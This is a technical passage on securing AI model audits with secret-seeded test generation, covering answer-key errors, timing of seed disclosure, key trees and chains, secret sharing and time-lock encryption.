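The auditor must explain what happened to every candidate number, or it could drop an inconvenient question and blame a crash. Solberg describes a similar problem, in which a server refuses to answer until a client's nonce gives a favorable seed, and suggests that clients count refusals. Sable's integer model can also stop without an answer when a value goes out of range. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text, but the auditor should still publish a rule for handling one.

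### When a model writes the answer key

Items can match exactly and still have wrong answers, as with the power-systems benchmark. Suppose 3% of the answers in the key are wrong and the lender's model, which has 97% true accuracy, never makes the same mistakes as the key. Its expected score falls to about 94.1%, and it would pass a 1,000-question test with a 95% mark only about one time in eight. A model that shares the key's mistakes gets credit for wrong answers.

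For loan questions, the auditor can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program choose the numbers and compute the answer, as the loan generator does, and using the language model only for the wording. A fixed rule can reject any text that leaves out one of the numbers. The rule would not catch a model that changed "5% a year" to "5% a month", so people still need to read a sample of spare draws, as they would for any generator.

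Some questions have no formula for the answer, such as whether a reply to a complaint is accurate and polite. The auditor can have several people answer a random sample of these questions under instructions fixed in advance, and use their answers to estimate how often the answer key is wrong. Errors in the key can change a model's score by at most the share of the key that is wrong. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model that scores 95% has answered at least 92% of the questions correctly, and the certificate should state the lower figure.

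## When the seed is disclosed

An outsider can detect an edited question or a wrong answer key only by regenerating the questions, which requires the seed unless the auditor proves the questions' origin without disclosing anything. But disclosing the 32-byte seed so the public can check one audit can also expose the questions in others, so the auditor has to choose carefully when to disclose it.

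### Moving the opening date

Suppose an audit of the lender's model runs as follows:

1. On 1 March, the auditor publishes commitments to the generator G and the secret s, and names a beacon round on 9 March.
2. On 8 March, the lender commits to its model.
3. On 9 March, the beacon emits R. The auditor computes the key k = PRF_s(R), derives the questions from k and sends the lender 1,000 of them.
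4. On 20 March, the lender proves its score and the auditor announces the verdict.
5. On 21 March, the auditor opens s.

If the auditor opened s on 5 March in an audit without a beacon value, the lender could compute the exact questions and train on them before committing, which would make the score meaningless. With a beacon value, nobody can compute k until R exists, even if s is already open. But the secret would no longer protect the test from anyone who learns R early, such as a corrupt beacon operator.

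By the time of an opening late on 8 March, the lender can no longer change its weights, but it can compute its own score as soon as R appears. If the score is failing, the lender can invent a reason to withdraw before the test officially starts. A public register that counts every audit from its first commitment removes most of this advantage.

By 12 March the lender already has the 1,000 questions, so disclosing the seed then would reveal only the 500 reserve questions. Suppose question 1,001 replaces the first question that the auditor strikes out for a faulty answer key, question 1,002 the second, and so on. The lender could see which replacements its model gets right and stop objecting before reaching one it gets wrong. The lender gains little from this if its model is about 95% accurate, since the model would get about 19 out of 20 replacements right anyway. The auditor loses more, because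 it can't use the remaining reserve questions for a surprise check next year.

If the auditor never discloses the seed s, no one else can verify that the questions came from it. The lender can confirm that G could have produced each question, but a hand-picked set would pass that check too. A regulator who verifies the score proof learns how the model did on these questions, but not how the auditor got them. Customers and courts can't check at all. The auditor could disclose s to the regulator in private, but everyone else would then have to trust the regulator.

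Delay also weakens the evidence. A checker needs the exact software that the auditor used, and old software gets harder to rebuild every year.

### What a full opening exposes

Even on 21 March, opening s discloses more than the lender's test. Anyone can now compute the reserve questions.

The auditor may also have planned to give a second lender the same test so that their scores are comparable. If the second lender hasn't committed to its model by 21 March, it can train on the questions. The first lender could have leaked them anyway, so a shared test is safe only if both lenders commit to their models before either sees a question.

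Disclosing the seed also exposes later tests. When the beacon emits a new value R′, anyone who knows s can compute PRF_s(R′) and generate the next test immediately. A lender that committed before R′ appeared can't train on that test, so the round still works, but the test is as public as if the auditor had used the beacon value alone. If the audit doesn't use beacon values, anyone who knows s and can guess the next audit identifier can generate next year's test today.

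Using a new secret for every audit avoids this, but auditors who test many owners may prefer to commit once and then open each round separately.

### Opening one round at a time

#### A key for each owner and round

Suppose the auditor will test three lenders, A, B and C, in each of four quarters. From a master seed s, the auditor derives twelve round keys, such as k_A1 = PRF_s("round key", lender A, quarter 1). Before the first audit, the auditor commits to each key separately and publishes a Merkle root over the twelve commitments.

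The seed of lender A's first test is PRF_k_A1(R), where R is that round's beacon value. After the verdict, the auditor discloses k_A1, its salt and four hashes, 192 bytes in all. Anyone can check these against the root and recompute the test, but learns nothing useful about the other eleven keys.

The opening doesn't show that k_A1 came from s, but this doesn't matter because the auditor fixed the key before R appeared and would have gained nothing by choosing it by hand. Deriving the keys from a master seed only lets the auditor back up one secret instead of twelve.

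Separate keys give each lender different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare. If two lenders both have 95% true accuracy and each takes a 1,000-question test, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

#### A tree of keys

An auditor who wants to open 1,000 questions of a round and keep its 500 reserve questions hidden can't do so with round keys, but can with a construction that Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published in the 1980s. It stretches a 32-byte value into 64 random-looking bytes, then does the same to each half, and so on. The result is a tree with the seed at the root and one value for each item at the leaves.

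With eight items, numbered 0 to 7, the tree has three levels below the root. If the auditor publishes the root's left half, anyone can compute the leaves of items 0 to 3. Items 4 to 7 stay hidden, because nobody can work backwards from the left half to the root. Item 5 is 101 in binary, so the path from the root to its leaf goes right, left, then right. To disclose everything except item 5, the auditor publishes three values, which cover items 0 to 3, items 6 and 7, and item 4.

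For 1,500 questions, the auditor needs a tree with 2,048 leaves. The first 1,000 leaves divide into complete branches of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8, so the auditor can disclose all of those leaves and no others by publishing six values. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, publishing ten values discloses every question but one, which helps if one question turns out to contain something the auditor shouldn't publish.

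The auditor hashes every leaf before the beacon round and publishes a Merkle root over the hashes, so that a checker can later confirm that a disclosed branch belongs to the original tree. The leaves need no salt, since nobody can guess a random 32-byte value. In the 1,500-question example, a checker recomputes and hashes the first 1,000 leaves, combines these hashes with three others, and compares the result with the root. The six values and three hashes take 288 bytes. Question i uses the random bits PRF_x_i(R), where x_i is its leaf, to keep the auditor from choosing convenient leaves.

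#### A chain of keys

An auditor who opens rounds in order can shorten each opening to one 32-byte key. *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to authenticate broadcasts with keys that the sender releases late. The sender attaches to each message a code computed with a key that nobody else has yet. Receivers store the message and check the code once the sender releases the key.

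The auditor computes a chain of keys, starting from the last one. For four audit rounds, the auditor picks a random K_4 and computes K_3 = F(K_4), K_2 = F(K_3), K_1 = F(K_2) and K_0 = F(K_1), where F is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The auditor signs and publishes K_0. After the verdict in round 1, the auditor releases K_1, and anyone can check that F(K_1) = K_0. After round 2, the auditor releases K_2, and anyone can check that F(K_2) = K_1.

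If the auditor goes silent after round 1 and loses K_1, releasing K_2 recovers K_1, because F(K_2) is K_1. For the test, the auditor uses a second key derived from the chain key. Perrig and colleagues do the same because using one key for two purposes can create a weakness.

TESLA receivers accept a message only if its key was certainly still secret when the message arrived, given the maximum clock error. The same test works for model commitments. If K_2 is due to be released at noon and the clocks may differ by up to a minute, a server should reject any commitment for round 2 that arrives after 11:59.

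However, a released key doesn't prove any dates. Once K_1 is public, anyone can compute the questions of round 1 and claim that some model answered them in March. TESLA has the same limit, because a receiver knows that a message is genuine but can't prove it to a third party. An audit therefore needs dated commitments from both sides, which independent registration servers can certify.

If the auditor releases each key in the next round's announcement, K_4 is never released, because round 4 is the last. TESLA's sender solves this by ending with an empty message that contains the last key.

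| Method | What the auditor publishes in advance | What opening one round discloses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round keys | A Merkle root over the key commitments | One owner's whole round, including its reserve questions | All or nothing within a round |
| Tree | A Merkle root over the leaf hashes | Any set of questions the auditor chooses | More values to publish if the set is scattered |
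| Chain | The end of the chain, K_0 | That round and all earlier ones | A dispute that delays one opening delays every later one |

An auditor can combine the methods by using a round key as the root of a tree, and can then disclose one lender's 1,000 questions without revealing the reserve or the other lenders' questions.

### When the auditor does not open

All of these methods fail if the auditor refuses to open, loses the seed or goes out of business.

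In Karamuk and colleagues' sampling protocol, an item selected by the beacon counts as failed if the dataset holder doesn't open it. Audit standards treat a selected item the same way when an auditor can't apply any procedure to it. The rule works because a holder who refuses to open an item weakens their own claim.

In a model audit, the auditor holds the seed, but the verdict affects the owner. If the auditor never discloses the seed, the audit should certify nothing but stay on the public register with its original verdict, and the auditor should pay for a new audit by someone else. Counting an undisclosed pass as a failure would let a hostile auditor fail a good model by withholding the seed. Ignoring an undisclosed failure would let an auditor who favoured the owner erase a bad result and let the owner try again, which amounts to a redraw.

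Other commit-and-open schemes need a similar rule. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes that a language model judging another model's answer publish a salted hash of its score before the answer's author is revealed. The judge then submits the score and the salt, and a blockchain program records the score if the hash matches. An operator who dislikes the score after seeing the author's name could withhold it.

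A penalty doesn't bring back a lost seed, so the auditor should also arrange for the opening to happen without their help.

#### Sharing the seed among custodians

An auditor can use threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, to split a secret so that any two of three custodians can recover it but one alone learns nothing. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 13. The auditor picks a random step, say 4, and adds it to 7 once for the first custodian, twice for the second and three times for the third. The custodians get 11, 2 (from 15) and 6 (from 19).

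The first two custodians can recover the secret by comparing their shares. The step from 11 to 2 is −9, which equals 4 modulo 13, and subtracting that step from 11 gives the secret, 7. The first custodian alone knows only that the secret plus the step equals 11 modulo 13, so any secret from 0 to 12 is possible. A real seed needs a prime larger than 2^256 instead of 13, and thresholds above two use a curve instead of a straight line.

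An auditor might give shares of the seed to a regulator, a university, a consumer group and two other auditors, with any three able to reconstruct it. If each custodian independently has a 5% chance of losing or withholding its share, the chance that the seed can't be recovered is 0.12%. If each independently has a 5% chance of leaking its share early, the chance of a full leak is also 0.12%. Real custodians aren't independent, since the same lawsuit or political pressure could reach several of them.

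The custodians also need to know that their shares are genuine, because a dishonest auditor could distribute shares of the wrong number. Verifiable secret sharing, an extension of the method, lets each custodian check its share against published values.

#### Sealing the seed until a date

With time-lock encryption, the auditor does not need to choose custodians. The auditor publishes an encrypted copy of s and its salt that nobody can read until a chosen time, after which anyone can.

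*tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) builds such a scheme on drand, the network that emits a signed random value every three seconds. It uses identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as an email address, can serve as a public key, and an authority issues the matching private key. In *tlock*, the text is the number of a future drand round, and the network's signature on that number is the private key. Once the network publishes the signature, anyone can decrypt the file. The nodes do no extra work, and nobody has to notify them when sealing a file.

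The scheme requires a network whose nodes sign only the round number, because the sender has to know in advance exactly what they will sign. At 28,800 rounds a day, an auditor who wants the seed to become readable in 90 days encrypts it to the round that comes 2,592,000 rounds after the current one.

Older proposals avoid such a network. Gailly and colleagues list time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 and which take a long computation to solve. Someone has to run that computation, and faster hardware finishes it early.

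Nobody can postpone the opening of a time lock, even if the audit is late. Suppose the auditor seals the seed until 1 June, but the lender's commitment slips from March to 15 June. Without a beacon value, the lender has two weeks to train on the questions. If the questions also depend on a beacon value R, everyone can compute them as soon as R appears. The rules should therefore say that a seed is void if the lender hasn't committed before the lock opens. Sealing only the round key limits the loss to one round. The auditor can also set a later opening date, but the public then waits longer to check an audit that ran on time.

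The sealed file might also contain nonsense, which nobody would discover until the date. A zero-knowledge proof that the file contains the opening of the seed commitment would prevent this. Without one, a file that doesn't match the commitment should count as a refusal.

The seed's secrecy now depends on the drand nodes. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, a threshold of malicious nodes could generate all future values and decrypt sealed files early, and the current network, quicknet, started with 22 nodes run by 18 organisations. An auditor who seals s with drand shouldn't take R from drand as well, because colluding nodes could then compute the questions before the lender commits. NIST's beacon could supply R instead.

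A quantum computer could also break the encryption. drand's *security assessment of tlock* suggests relying on the encryption for about five years, which is long enough for a seed that is disclosed within months.

Shutdown is a more practical risk. In 2023, drand decided to replace its fastnet network with quicknet, whose signatures comply with a newer standard. drand (2023) warned that nobody could ever decrypt files sealed to rounds after fastnet's shutdown, because the network would never emit the required signatures. drand later told users to migrate by 31 October 2024. An auditor who had sealed a seed to a fastnet round due in 2025 would have needed to seal it again while they still had a copy. If the whole League of Entropy closed, its members would delete their keys, according to drand's *What is Timelock Encryption?*.

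An auditor worried about shutdown can both seal the seed and give shares of it to custodians. This makes loss less likely, but the seed can then leak in two ways.

### A seed that must stay closed

*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) describes a protocol in which a company publishes the hash of a seed before an audit begins and never discloses the seed. The audit concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a service looks up documents in an index and passes the best matches to a language model. The service has many client organisations, each with its own index, and adds random noise to each document's match score so that users can't easily tell whether a particular document is in the index.

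Before the audit window opens, the provider publishes a SHA-256 hash of a random seed of at least 256 bits. For each query, the provider hashes the seed together with the account, the client, the query and the time, and turns the result into noise. Publishing the seed's hash stops the provider from choosing convenient noise afterwards.

If the provider disclosed the seed when the window closed, a verifier could recompute the noise, but could also subtract it to recover the true scores. If a noisy score is 0.91 and the seed gives noise of 0.13, the true score is 0.78. Burnat therefore rejects disclosure, and the provider instead keeps the seed hidden and proves in zero knowledge that each query's noise came from it.

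Proving takes a lot of computation. Burnat estimates about nine seconds per query for an index of 100,000 documents. The estimate comes from a model of the computation required, since Burnat hasn't measured a deployed system. A verifier who checks 1,400 randomly chosen records would almost certainly notice if 1% of all records broke the rules, but would probably miss the violations if only a handful did.

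The auditor usually holds the seed for test questions, whereas the company under audit holds Burnat's seed. Test questions also usually lose most of their value once the company has seen them, while Burnat's seed protects other people's documents, which stay private after the audit ends.

With some test generators, disclosing the seed would expose private data. Suppose an auditor builds loan questions from real customers' records and uses the seed to shift each amount by a random sum. Anyone with the seed could undo the shifts and recover the real figures. The auditor should therefore never disclose the seed, and should prove the origin of the questions another way.

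### Choosing between early and late disclosure

The main argument for opening the seed right after the verdict is that people start relying on a certificate at once. If the auditor swapped 51 questions by hand and opens the seed a year later, customers will have trusted a false verdict for a year. A lender that failed unfairly may have lost contracts by then.

Disputes are also easier to settle soon after the test, while the lender still has its records, the auditor's staff remember what they did, and checkers can install the same software. If outsiders find a mistake in the answer key, the auditor can fix the generator before the next round.

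The argument for delaying disclosure is strongest when the seed still protects something the auditor needs, such as the reserve questions. Opening the generator along with the seed also reveals its templates to future owners. Round keys and trees remove much of the conflict between disclosure and secrecy, because the auditor can open the used questions now and the reserve when the certificate expires.

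Reuse is a bigger problem with a fixed private dataset because, as Karamuk and colleagues point out, repeated audits disclose a growing share of it. If each audit opens a random 10%, five audits disclose about 41%. A generator can produce new questions for every round, so opening one round doesn't use up the supply unless the generator has few possible questions. Any owner can already list all the loan generator's questions, so keeping its round keys secret after the verdict would protect only the reserve.

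If the test items are sensitive, the auditor may be justified in never disclosing the seed to the public. For example, a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen might contain correct answers that nobody should publish, and anyone with the seed and the generator could recreate them. The auditor can instead publish a proof of the questions' origin and disclose the seed only to a few vetted reviewers. The public then relies on the proof to confirm where the questions came from and on the reviewers to judge their quality.

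An intermediate option is to issue a provisional certificate with the verdict and make it final only after the seed has been open for, say, 30 days without a successful challenge. This doesn't work for seeds that stay closed, but it gives the auditor of an ordinary test a reason to open the seed promptly.

The auditor should commit to the date and extent of the opening along with G and s. Otherwise, an auditor with something to hide can claim after the verdict that the seed must stay secret. Any later change needs its own signed notice. Perrig and colleagues warn against announcing a new schedule only within the message stream, because a receiver who misses the notice will go on trusting keys that are already public. In an audit, a regulator who misses the notice could accept a model commitment made after the questions came out.
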